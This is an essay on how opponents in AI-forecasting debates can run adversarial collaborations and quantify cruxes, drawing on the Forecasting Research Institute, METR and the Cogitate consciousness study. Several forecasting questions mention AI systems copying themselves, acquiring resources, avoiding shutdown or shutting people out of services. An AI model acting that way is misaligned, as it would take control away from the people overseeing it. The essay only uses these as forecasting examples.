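Mellers and colleagues offered eight suggestions for future collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) later gathered advice from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. The steps below combine both sets of advice. The running example is whether better models or better agent software explains recent progress in AI programming, a question Gary Marcus and defenders of scaling would probably answer differently.

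1. Choose opponents who have a real, well-defined disagreement and are willing to learn from each other. If the best-known advocates decline, their close colleagues may be able to represent the same view with less at stake.

2. Appoint an arbiter whom both sides trust. The arbiter settles arguments about the design, collects the data and keeps control of it. If one side walks out, the arbiter may publish with the other and report what happened.

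3. Agree on a first test whose results the two sides predict differently. In the example, the arbiter could run an old model in new software and a new model in old software on the same sealed set of tasks. The defender of scaling predicts that the new model in old software will do better, and the skeptic predicts the opposite.

4. Record what would change each side's mind, at least to some extent. Each side also explains in advance how it would interpret a result it doesn't expect, and the arbiter keeps the record. If the sides distrust each other's unpublished results, the first test should include a replication that both accept.

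5. Assume that the first test will be inconclusive, and let each side propose one more. People often think of good objections only after they see a result they dislike, and a second round lets them test those objections.

6. Commit in advance to a joint article, whatever the outcome. If disagreements remain, each side writes its own discussion, with a length limit that the arbiter enforces.

7. Set deadlines for the experiments and the writing, because delay tends to turn disagreement into hostility. The arbiter has the casting vote on where to publish.

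Scholars who finish an adversarial collaboration usually think it was worth the trouble. Of the 29 surveyed by Isch and colleagues, 27 said they would do it again, though 9 of them had reservations. The respondents found it harder than ordinary research, mainly because the sides argued at length over methods, but most reported little or no personal conflict. None thought the result was of lower quality than their other work.

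Changing people's minds was harder. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. No participant thought the results favored their opponent's view over their own, and five complained that their opponent had changed too little. These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because everyone who responded came from a project that had been published or was close to publication.

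Still, stubbornness may not be the only reason participants keep their views. One arbiter of several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought the results hadn't warranted it, because both sides had usually exaggerated beforehand. A paradigm skeptic and a defender of scaling might likewise find that each is right about different kinds of task, which would be useful to a forecaster even if neither changed sides.

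### A test of two theories of consciousness

The best-known recent collaboration shows how hard it is to write predictions that two sides disagree about. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska et al., *Nature*, 2025) reports work by the Cogitate Consortium, which brought together advocates of both theories and neutral researchers. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this process. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and its physical basis is probably mostly toward the back of the brain.

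The consortium tested the two sides' predictions about the brain because neither theory's mathematical or computational core is easy to test directly. It showed faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes to 256 people for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers scanned 120 of them with functional magnetic resonance imaging, recorded magnetic fields from 102, and recorded from electrodes already implanted in the other 34, who were epilepsy patients. Neutral teams collected and analyzed the data. For the two noninvasive methods, they tuned the analysis on a third of the data and tested the predictions on the rest.

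| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does activity reveal what a person sees? | At the back, and the front adds nothing | At the front as well | Category at both, but orientation mostly only at the back |
| What happens while the image stays visible? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | The front responds when the image appears and when it vanishes | Some lasting activity at the back, and a response at the front only when the image appeared |
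| Which areas synchronize? | Areas within the back, throughout | Front and back, briefly | The measure chosen in advance supported neither |

The most serious problem for workspace theory was that none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of responses. The same analysis found the pair at ten electrodes elsewhere, so a weak method probably doesn't explain the result. The most direct problem for integrated information theory was that the back of the brain showed no lasting synchronization. That evidence is weaker, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas relevant to the test, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

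Advocates of integrated information theory responded that the results supported their overall claim. They counted their first two predictions as successes and admitted that the third had failed. Their opponents published their own interpretation of the data, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*. The consortium had expected competing interpretations and planned a discussion that would present the views of each side and of the neutral researchers. It declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. The New York Times (2025) reported that the project, whose planning began in 2018, ran into the sharp conflicts its organizers had hoped to avoid.

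An earlier study, *Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics*, had already suggested that the predictions were part of the problem. It had developed the technique of varying how long an image stays visible, and it found that activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the image, while the front responded only briefly and also didn't respond when the image vanished. It concluded that the two predictions about timing didn't really conflict, because the two regions may contribute different parts of an experience. The test could show that a prediction was wrong, but confirming one side's prediction didn't refute the other's.

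*(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* makes a second criticism, that all three predictions were peripheral to the theories. An advocate can give up a claim about a brain region and keep the theory's mathematics. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged this risk themselves.

The paradigm dispute has the same weakness. LeCun could concede that AI proves theorems without giving up his view, because his main claim is about the physical world. A collaboration with him should therefore test physical planning, and one with Sutton should test learning after release.

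### The 2023 project on AI risk

The most thorough published attempt at an adversarial collaboration about AI came from the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2022, the institute had run a large forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster (a generalist with a top record in past forecasting tournaments) gave 0.38%. Months of discussion had barely moved either group, and critics suspected that the participants hadn't engaged seriously with each other's arguments.

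Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the follow-up, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 "skeptics", who doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe, and 11 "concerned" participants. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the earlier tournament, all of whom had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1%. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, recommended or approved members of this group.

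The project's central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. It did not cover whether the current paradigm can reach transformative AI.

Participants argued on an online forum and held a one-on-one video call with someone from the other group every two weeks. On each call, they summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. The organizers moderated about 35 of these calls. The organizers and participants produced around 250 ideas for cruxes, and the organizers collected ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them. The skeptics also read material on AI risk and questioned outside experts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

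| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end | Range, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. In odds, the concerned group's median was about 330 times the skeptical group's at the start and still about 210 times at the end.

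Even this modest convergence may have had little to do with the debate. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention to AI. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said the policy response was the reason. One of the three went from 60% to 30%. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one raised a forecast only to correct a typing error.

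Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for why the disagreement lasted.

If the disagreement came from misunderstanding, more contact should have brought the groups together. In a final survey, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other group said for itself. Both sides knew, for example, that skeptics thought killing every human would be very hard, and that the concerned group thought nobody knew how to align AI with human goals. The researchers count this as moderate evidence against misunderstanding. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' account of the concerned group's case left out its argument that survival would require many things to go right.

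Different expectations about what would happen by 2030 seem to explain little of the disagreement between the groups. If they explained much of it, knowing how the near-term questions turned out should have removed much of the gap, but one of the best questions was expected to close only about 5% of it.

**Different expectations for the long run.** This explanation had substantial support. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause a very bad outcome within a thousand years, and the skeptics gave a fairly similar 30%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. The concerned group expected most of this risk before 2100, while the skeptics spread it over the whole period. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic expected this in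 2450.

**Different worldviews.** Skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that many species died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived, and it trusted long theoretical arguments more. One reader of the summary thought this greater trust in theory came from the debate itself, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument is probably weak if it fails to persuade people with good forecasting records.

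The two groups barely disagreed about AI capability. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The skeptics were therefore not paradigm skeptics as a group, although one argued that progress on current models might not generalize to general intelligence. The 0.12% figure is not evidence that forecasters doubt advanced AI.

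The result may also be weak evidence about how a debate over the paradigm would go. People will learn much sooner whether robots can do housework than whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, so near-term evidence could matter more in that debate. But paradigm skeptics may be as attached to their theories as the people in this project were to their worldviews. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is the journal version of the study, published in *Risk Analysis*. Its subtitle refers to "the limits of adversarial collaboration", while the original report's subtitle referred to "potential and pitfalls".

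### The 2025 search for near-term disagreements

A smaller effort dealt more directly with what AI will be able to do. In July 2025, Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027*, Sayash Kapoor of *AI as Normal Technology*, and the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group in Washington. They looked for near-term predictions on which the two camps strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none.

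Carlini then brought the wider group together and drafted the joint statement that Asterisk published in November 2025. The statement included forecasts and listed policies that both camps supported, such as outside audits of AI developers, protection for whistleblowers, and keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own.

The group shared several modest forecasts. They thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that until it did, AI would mostly serve as a tool that can't work alone for long periods. They expected the world in early 2029 to look "basically like it does today", with most people still having jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of that year.

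This collaboration did not settle the paradigm question either. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly expect slow adoption, and none of the three leading paradigm skeptics took part. One reader asked whether the dates in *AI 2027* depended on qualitative breakthroughs or only on scaling the current paradigm. The same reader asked Narayanan and Kapoor whether they assumed that nobody would find a way for AI to learn continually. A collaboration on the paradigm could start with those two questions.

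### How the shared forecasts have held up

By December 2026, one of the group's shared forecasts looked on track and another did not. The group had thought it possible that, by 2027 or 2028, a single AI system would beat human experts on most existing benchmarks without being tuned for each one, possibly including ARC-AGI-3, an interactive puzzle test that was not yet out. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on that test with software adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The gap between the two scores leaves some doubt about whether the system can do this without tuning, but progress is at least on schedule.

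The forecast about science has done much worse. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (LessWrong, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

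If mathematics counts as science, the forecast failed more than two years before its date. A defender could answer that discovering science independently also means choosing the question and running experiments. As some evidence for that distinction, Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) that two models, given thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Credit for the Navier–Stokes result is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The joint statement doesn't define "independently" or "science", so nobody can score the forecast definitively. But AI in 2026 already looks very different from what the group seems to have imagined even for 2029.

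Agreement between opponents is therefore not evidence that they are right. It would be better evidence if their errors were independent, but people who follow the same field read the same papers and test the same models. Suppose two forecasters' errors each have variance σ², and the correlation between them is ρ. The variance of their average is:

σ²(1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging two forecasts halves the error variance if their errors are independent, but reduces it by only 5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.9. Opponents who disagree about the 2030s may still share nearly all their assumptions about the next three years, so averaging their short-term forecasts may improve accuracy very little.

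The wording of the statement may also have hidden a disagreement. *AI 2027* only barely agreed that strong AGI would not arrive before 2029, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect it any time soon. If one person gives an event a 40% chance and another gives it 5%, both can sign a statement that it probably won't happen. If it does happen, the likelihood ratio is 0.40 / 0.05 = 8 in favor of the first person's view, which is strong evidence. The July workshop looked for strong disagreements, and it might have found some useful ones by comparing probabilities instead.

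The two camps ended their statement by saying they were still working together on metrics that would give an early sign of whose forecast was coming true.

### Choices for an organizer

An organizer first has to decide how many people to include. A pair can design a test in detail, but their disagreement may be peculiar to them. With 11 people on each side, as in the 2023 project, the median doesn't depend on one person, but only a few participants can get to know each other's views well. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked whether a smaller group that works well together, with more time, research support and in-person meetings, would do better. For the paradigm dispute, several pairs under one arbiter would probably work best, since a single team of skeptics would disagree about what to test. Each pair could focus on one ingredient that skeptics say is missing.

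The organizer should also set the same minimum hours for both sides and let each side assign reading to the other. In 2023, participants could choose to work 3 to 10 hours a week, and the extra reading and expert sessions were for the skeptics. This arrangement made sense for testing whether the skeptics had missed the case for concern, but it was a weaker test of whether the concerned group had missed the case against it.

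Recruitment needs particular care when careers and money depend on the answer. LeCun and Sutton have founded companies on their alternatives to language models, and Dario Amodei runs a company that sells language models. They know the arguments best, but conceding a point could hurt their careers and businesses. Researchers who share their views but have less at stake may concede more readily. Each camp should also confirm that the people on its side represent it well, so that it can't disown them after an unfavorable result.

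The arbiter should have no stake in either approach and needs enough money and computing power to run the tests without a developer's help. Arbiters in the survey by Isch and colleagues did a lot of diplomacy, such as pausing heated meetings, negotiating with the two sides in separate email threads and pressing busy people to meet deadlines. One hid the experimental conditions from herself until she had analyzed the data and written up the results.

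Speed matters more in AI than in most fields. The consciousness project took about seven years from first plans to publication, and GPT-2 was new seven years ago. A collaboration on AI should aim to finish its first round within months and keep some tasks sealed for models that don't exist yet.

Some problems show up early enough to fix.

| Warning sign | What the organizer can do |
|---|---|
| Both sides' predictions could come true together | Ask each side how likely it thinks the other's predicted result is, and drop the test if the answers are close |
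| A side would keep its view whatever happened | Ask which claim it would be most reluctant to give up, and test that |
| The sides agree on every near-term forecast | Replace "probably" with percentages and compare them |
| Participants can't state the other side's case to its satisfaction | Hold more calls before designing the test |
| Forecasts move, but participants say the news moved them | Compare them with similar people who forecast over the same weeks without meeting opponents |
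| A new interpretation appears after an unwelcome result | Publish it next to the interpretation that the arbiter recorded beforehand |

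## Finding cruxes and measuring how far they would move each side

Opponents who want to design a test together need a question whose answer could change both their views. They can look for one in conversation, using a method called double crux, and then use conditional forecasts to estimate how much the answer would change each person's view. The estimates are often disappointing, because an answer can change both views a lot and still leave the two people almost as far apart as before.

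### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality, a California nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches double crux to pairs of people who disagree. A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their mind about the main dispute. It is a double crux if it is a crux for both people and they disagree about it. One of them must then be wrong about the claim, and that person has a reason to change sides on the main dispute too. The method goes roughly like this:

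1. Choose a disagreement that both people want to resolve, and on which each admits they could be wrong.
2. Make the disagreement concrete enough that both would recognize the same facts as settling it.
3. Separately, each person lists what they would have to learn to change their mind. They then compare lists and look for a claim that appears on both, with opposite answers.
4. Each person imagines finding out that they were wrong about the claim, and checks whether their view of the main dispute would really change.
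5. Treat the double crux as a new disagreement and repeat, until the pair reaches something they can look up or test.

Suppose Ana expects transformative AI by 2040. Tom doesn't, because he thinks current methods lack something essential and that a replacement will take decades. Each lists the claims behind their view. Tom's list starts with the claim that a model can't master a job if it stops learning after training, while Ana's includes the claim that a model can learn a job well enough from its own notes. They turn this into the question of whether, after six months in an unfamiliar office job, a model with fixed parameters and a notebook will have improved as much as a new employee.

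Tom imagines the answer is yes and finds he would drop most of his objection. Ana imagines the answer is no and finds she wouldn't care much, because developers could retrain the model every month on the work it had done. The question isn't a crux for her, so they change it to allow monthly retraining. Tom checks again and decides that if ordinary retraining is enough, nobody needs a new paradigm, so the new question is a crux for both of them.

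They then ask why they expect different answers. Tom thinks monthly retraining would make the model forget its older skills, and Ana thinks developers can prevent this. They could test that on an existing model within weeks.

Double crux works best when a person's view rests on one or two claims. Forecasters usually have many reasons for a probability like 70%, and losing one reason might lower it to 50%. It is more useful to ask them how far settling a claim would move their forecast.

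### Putting numbers on a crux

The Forecasting Research Institute measures this with three probabilities from each person: their present forecast of the outcome, the chance that the crux comes true, and their forecast of the outcome if it does. The forecast if the crux does not come true follows from the other three, because the two conditional forecasts must average back to the present one:

p = c × p(yes) + (1 − c) × p(no)

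Here p is the present forecast, c is the chance that the crux resolves yes, and p(yes) and p(no) are the forecasts after each answer. If the average of p(yes) and p(no), weighted by the chance of each answer, differed from p, the person would already expect to change the forecast and should do so now.

Suppose Ana gives transformative AI by 2040 a 70% chance and Tom gives it 10%. Their crux is whether a model will pass the office test by 2030.

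| | Ana | Tom | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast now | 70% | 10% | 60 points |
| Chance that the crux comes true | 60% | 20% | |
| Forecast if it does | 85% | 30% | 55 points |
| Forecast if it doesn't | 47.5% | 5% | 42.5 points |

Both sets of numbers are consistent. For Ana, 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 70%, and for Tom, 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

The averaging rule limits how much anyone can expect to move. Tom is at 10%, so he can think there is at most a one-in-seven chance that he will ever reach 70%, because one-seventh of 70% is 10%. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a skeptic who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of ever going above 1%.

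**Value of information** is how much one person expects to learn from the answer. The institute measures it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability forecasts are:

D(a, b) = a × log(a/b) + (1 − a) × log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

This is the improvement in logarithmic score that someone can expect from replacing forecast b with forecast a, if a is correct. Value of information averages the improvement over the two possible answers:

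VOI = c × D(p(yes), p) + (1 − c) × D(p(no), p)

The institute chose a logarithmic measure because many participants' forecasts were very low, and counting percentage points would give almost no weight to changes like a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%. The raw values are hard to interpret, so the institute divides them by the value of asking an oracle whether the outcome will happen. Ana's crux is worth about 13% as much to her as the oracle's answer, and Tom's is worth about 14% as much to him. Both scores would be excellent by the standards of the studies below.

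**Value of discrimination** is how much the answer should narrow the gap between two people. The institute measures their disagreement by adding the divergence in both directions:

J(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

It then subtracts the disagreement they can expect after the answer from the disagreement they have now:

VOD = J(now) − [w × J(if yes) + (1 − w) × J(if no)]

Ana and Tom disagree about how likely a yes is, so the weight w has to be a compromise. The institute converts each person's probability of a yes to odds and takes the geometric mean. Ana's odds are 1.5 and Tom's are 0.25, so the compromise is √(1.5 × 0.25) ≈ 0.61, or a probability of 38%. With that weight, resolving the crux would remove about 29% of their disagreement on the logarithmic measure. In percentage points, the gap would shrink from 60 to about 47, or by 21%.

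The institute calls a question a convergent crux if its value of discrimination is positive and a divergent crux if that value is negative, which means the two people can expect to disagree more once they know the answer.

### Why a good question may close little of the gap

If the model passes the office test, Tom's forecast triples, rising by 20 points, and Ana's rises by 15. Both forecasts change a lot, but in the same direction, so the gap shrinks by only 5 points. If the model fails, Ana's forecast drops by 22.5 points and Tom's by 5, so the gap shrinks by 17.5 points because Ana moves further.

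The expected gap is 0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 42.5 = 50 points by Ana's probabilities and 0.2 × 55 + 0.8 × 42.5 = 45 points by Tom's. Ana expects her own forecast to stay at 70% on average, but she expects Tom's to rise to 20% on average, because she finds the crux more likely than he does. Tom expects his own forecast to stay the same on average and Ana's to fall to 55%. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that such differences are an opportunity to bet.

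As long as Ana's forecast stays above Tom's, the narrowing that Ana expects is simple to calculate:

(Ana's chance of the crux − Tom's chance of the crux) × (Tom's forecast if yes − Tom's forecast if no)

This gives 0.40 × 25 = 10 points. The same formula with Ana's forecasts in the second bracket gives the 15 points that Tom expects.

If two people agree about how likely a crux is to turn out true, they can't expect resolving it to bring them closer, however much it would move each of them. This helps explain why the 2025 workshop between *AI 2027* and its critics had so few useful cruxes. The two camps shared most of their near-term forecasts, so neither could expect near-term events to win over the other.

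The formula also shows that a crux could close the whole gap only if Ana and Tom disagreed about it by at least 60 points and the answer determined the outcome almost completely. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, one person gives a 1% chance of extinction from AI and another gives 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused transformative economic growth by 2030, and almost zero if it didn't. Nearly all of their disagreement is about whether that growth will happen, so learning the answer would remove 99% of it. Real disagreements are rarely like this. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that if people disagree a lot, probably no single question would bring them much closer.

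### What the 2023 project found

As far as its organizers knew, the institute's 2023 project on AI catastrophe was the first to apply these measures to questions about AI. The project had 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants, and the organizers calculated the value of discrimination for each of the 121 pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant.

The best convergent crux was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants answered ten-minute and one-hour versions of this question, and one of the two was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs. No other question was best for more than seven pairs.

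Even so, the one-hour version would remove only 5.35% of the disagreement for the median pair, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Yael and Blake.

| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (skeptic) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that the crux comes true | 31.5% | 15% | |
| Forecast if it does | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 points |
| Forecast if it doesn't | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 points |

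Rosenberg and colleagues translate the 5.35% into a fall from 22.7 points to 21.48. Weighting the last two gaps directly gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, close to their 21.48. The narrowing depends on Yael becoming less worried if no such finding appears. By Yael's own odds, the gap would hardly change, because Blake would barely move either way.

The two groups also had different best cruxes. The table shows how much the median person in each group expected to learn from some of the questions, as a percentage of what they would learn from an oracle.

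| Question, for an answer by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Will at least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk forecasts? | 2.43% | 0% |
| Will two major powers be in a declared war for at least a year? | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Will METR find the three dangerous abilities? (one-hour version) | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Will the median superforecaster put the risk from AI at 5% or more? | 0.43% | 1.15% |
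| Will top superforecasters expect a technology that could cause extinction? | 0% | 0.45% |
| Will AI reliably write 10,000 lines of code without bugs? | 0.48% | 0% |
| Will AI solve one of a list of famous mathematics problems? | 0.29% | 0% |
| Will US economic growth average at least 4% a year from 2023? | 0% | 0% |

Each group's best question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Participants were probably treating such a change as a sign of new evidence, not planning to follow the crowd. But this kind of question leaves the evidence unspecified, and it can increase disagreement between opponents. For the median pair, the question about alignment researchers would increase disagreement by about 10%. The concerned member of that pair would go from 30% to 15% if the researchers changed their minds and to about 34% if they didn't, while the skeptic wouldn't move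 in either case and thought a change very unlikely. In the paradigm dispute, "Will Yann LeCun change his mind?" would probably have the same fault.

Near-term economic growth was a weak crux. Participants pointed out that the United States had grown by 4% a year in the 1980s and 1990s, and many saw no clear link between such growth and the risk from AI. A more extreme question asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median skeptic 2%. Despite this gap, the question was not an ideal crux, because ten participants said such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that powerful AI was dangerous, while others thought it would show that people could control it. For the median pair, learning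 the answer would increase disagreement by about 5%.

Most measures of AI capability were also weak, but this result probably doesn't carry over to the paradigm dispute. The two groups already agreed that AI would very likely surpass humans at most economically important cognitive work by 2100, so progress toward it had little bearing on what divided them. Someone who doubts that current methods can get there should learn much more from a capability test. Even in this project, a robotics question about whether an AI system could assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions did fairly well. It would remove 2.8% of the median pair's disagreement.

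The rankings are also uncertain. When Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly drew random new groups of 11 from their participants, the top few questions usually stayed near the top, but the order of many others was mostly noise.

### Conditional trees

Participants and organizers developed the 2023 questions together. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a more systematic way to find cruxes. A conditional tree starts with someone's forecast of an outcome and splits at an event that may or may not happen. Each branch can split again at a later event, and the end of each branch shows the forecast for that combination of events.

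The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. The interviews usually went as follows:

1. The interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.
2. They brainstormed events that could happen by an early date, usually 2030, that were at least 10% likely and would raise their forecast a lot.
3. They chose the best event, made it more specific, and gave a new forecast on the assumption that it had happened.
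4. They repeated this for two later dates, assuming each time that the earlier events had happened.

The team turned the results into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and their answers helped the team choose a shorter list. The same eight then spent about 20 minutes on each question on that list. For comparison, they also rated popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

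In the final comparison, nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than any of the ten popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). The best of these asked whether AI systems would shut a substantial number of people out of things like voting, banking or the internet, and it was 3.55% as informative as an oracle. The best popular question, which asked whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the main problems of aligning superintelligence, was 0.28% as informative as an oracle.

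The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The popular questions came from forecasting sites, where people predict events that interest them, and nobody had chosen the questions for how informative they are about extinction. All eight raters were also skeptics who had taken part in the 2023 project, and one very high rating could raise a question's average a lot. The highest-scoring question, at 6.34%, asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and meet an ineffectual response. It is informative partly because such an event would already be much of the way to extinction, so it would make a poor early warning.

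To save the experts' time, the study's team asked five colleagues who knew the experts' views well to guess which questions the experts would find informative. The guesses matched the experts' later ratings only weakly. A question about AI systems making purchases on their own, which the team had picked at random from the bottom half of the list, ranked second among the experts' 2030 questions. An organizer looking for cruxes in the paradigm dispute should therefore ask LeCun's colleagues directly what would change their minds, rather than rely on someone else's account of what should change them.

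The process was expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that produce only one or two questions each. They also found that interviewees tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events. Such an event can greatly change someone's mind if it happens, but it has a low value of information because it probably won't happen.

### METR's pilot study

A smaller study came closer to the paradigm dispute. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 10 superforecasters and 8 experts with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and METR published the results in August 2025 as *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. The survey covered the feedback loop from automated AI research that *AI 2027* relies on.

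They estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. METR defined progress by effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms. If a developer uses twice as much computation, and new algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

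| Median chance of a threefold acceleration | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no assumption | 20% | 8% | 12 points |
| If AI beats human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% | 2.5 points |

Almost all of the convergence came from the superforecasters. When they assumed that AI could do long, open-ended research, they gave nearly the same forecast as the experts. Much of their doubt about acceleration therefore seems to have been doubt that AI could do such research at all.

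A second assumption, that AI would beat humans on the day-long tasks in the RE-Bench test, made little difference to either group's forecasts. Many participants already expected this by 2027, and under the averaging rule, a result that is already expected can't move a forecast far. A superforecaster who gives a threefold acceleration an 8% chance and is 90% sure that AI will pass the test can't go above 8% / 0.9 ≈ 8.9% if it does. Some participants also doubted that the tasks were a good sample of AI research. One wrote that accelerating research depends heavily on novelty and open-ended planning, which RE-Bench doesn't capture well.

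METR concludes that seeing AI succeed at month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. It would, but the expected effect could be much smaller because AI might fail. Suppose the experts gave success a 40% chance and the superforecasters 20%, and that each group's median can be treated as one person's forecast. If AI failed, the experts' forecast would fall slightly to 19.7% and the superforecasters' to 5.5%, widening the gap to about 14 points. The expected gap would then be 9.5 points using the experts' odds of success and 11.8 using the superforecasters', compared with 12 now.

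The two groups also disagreed about what an acceleration would do to the world. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of global energy use in one year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. The experts' median forecast was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their forecasts when asked to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were split on this and expected technical and physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects. Success on month-long projects could therefore settle much of the argument with paradigm skeptics but very little of the argument with diffusion skeptics.

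The survey had 18 participants, and some of them disagreed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could easily change in a larger one. METR calls the results only suggestive.

### Where conditional forecasts go wrong

People sometimes give conditional forecasts that can't all be true. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a 1% chance that Alice leaves work on time, a 10% chance that her meeting ends by 5:30, and a 50% chance that she leaves on time if it does. The last two forecasts imply at least a 5% chance (10% × 50%) that she leaves on time. In general, the chance of the crux multiplied by the forecast if the crux comes true can't exceed the present forecast.

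The organizers checked 647 sets of forecasts and asked participants to correct any that broke this rule. Six sets still broke it or went uncorrected, and another seven implied that a catastrophe was either impossible or certain if the crux didn't come true, so the organizers dropped all 13. That is only 2% of the total, but four of them were for the skeptics' best crux, which was whether superforecasters would change their minds.

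Consistent forecasts can still be unreliable. One question asked participants to suppose that an AI disaster was followed by a deadlier one. After ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median forecast of a catastrophe rose to 37%. When the same group spent about an hour on the question, the median was 17%, lower than their forecast with no assumption about disasters. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

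Part of the trouble is that people imagine different events when they consider a "yes" answer to the same question. If the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may picture a system fighting off governments, while a skeptic pictures a laboratory demonstration that only technically qualifies. They might react the same way if they were picturing the same event. Ana and Tom could reduce this problem by describing two or three specific ways a model might pass their office test and giving a forecast for each.

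Adding up the effects of **correlated cruxes** can overstate how far someone would move. Suppose Tom would go from 10% to 30% if a model passed the office test, and would make the same move if household robots became reliable instead. Each result would multiply his odds by about 3.9. If the results were independent, together they would take him to about 62%. If both only reflected the same advance in learning, the second would add almost nothing, and he would stay near 30%.

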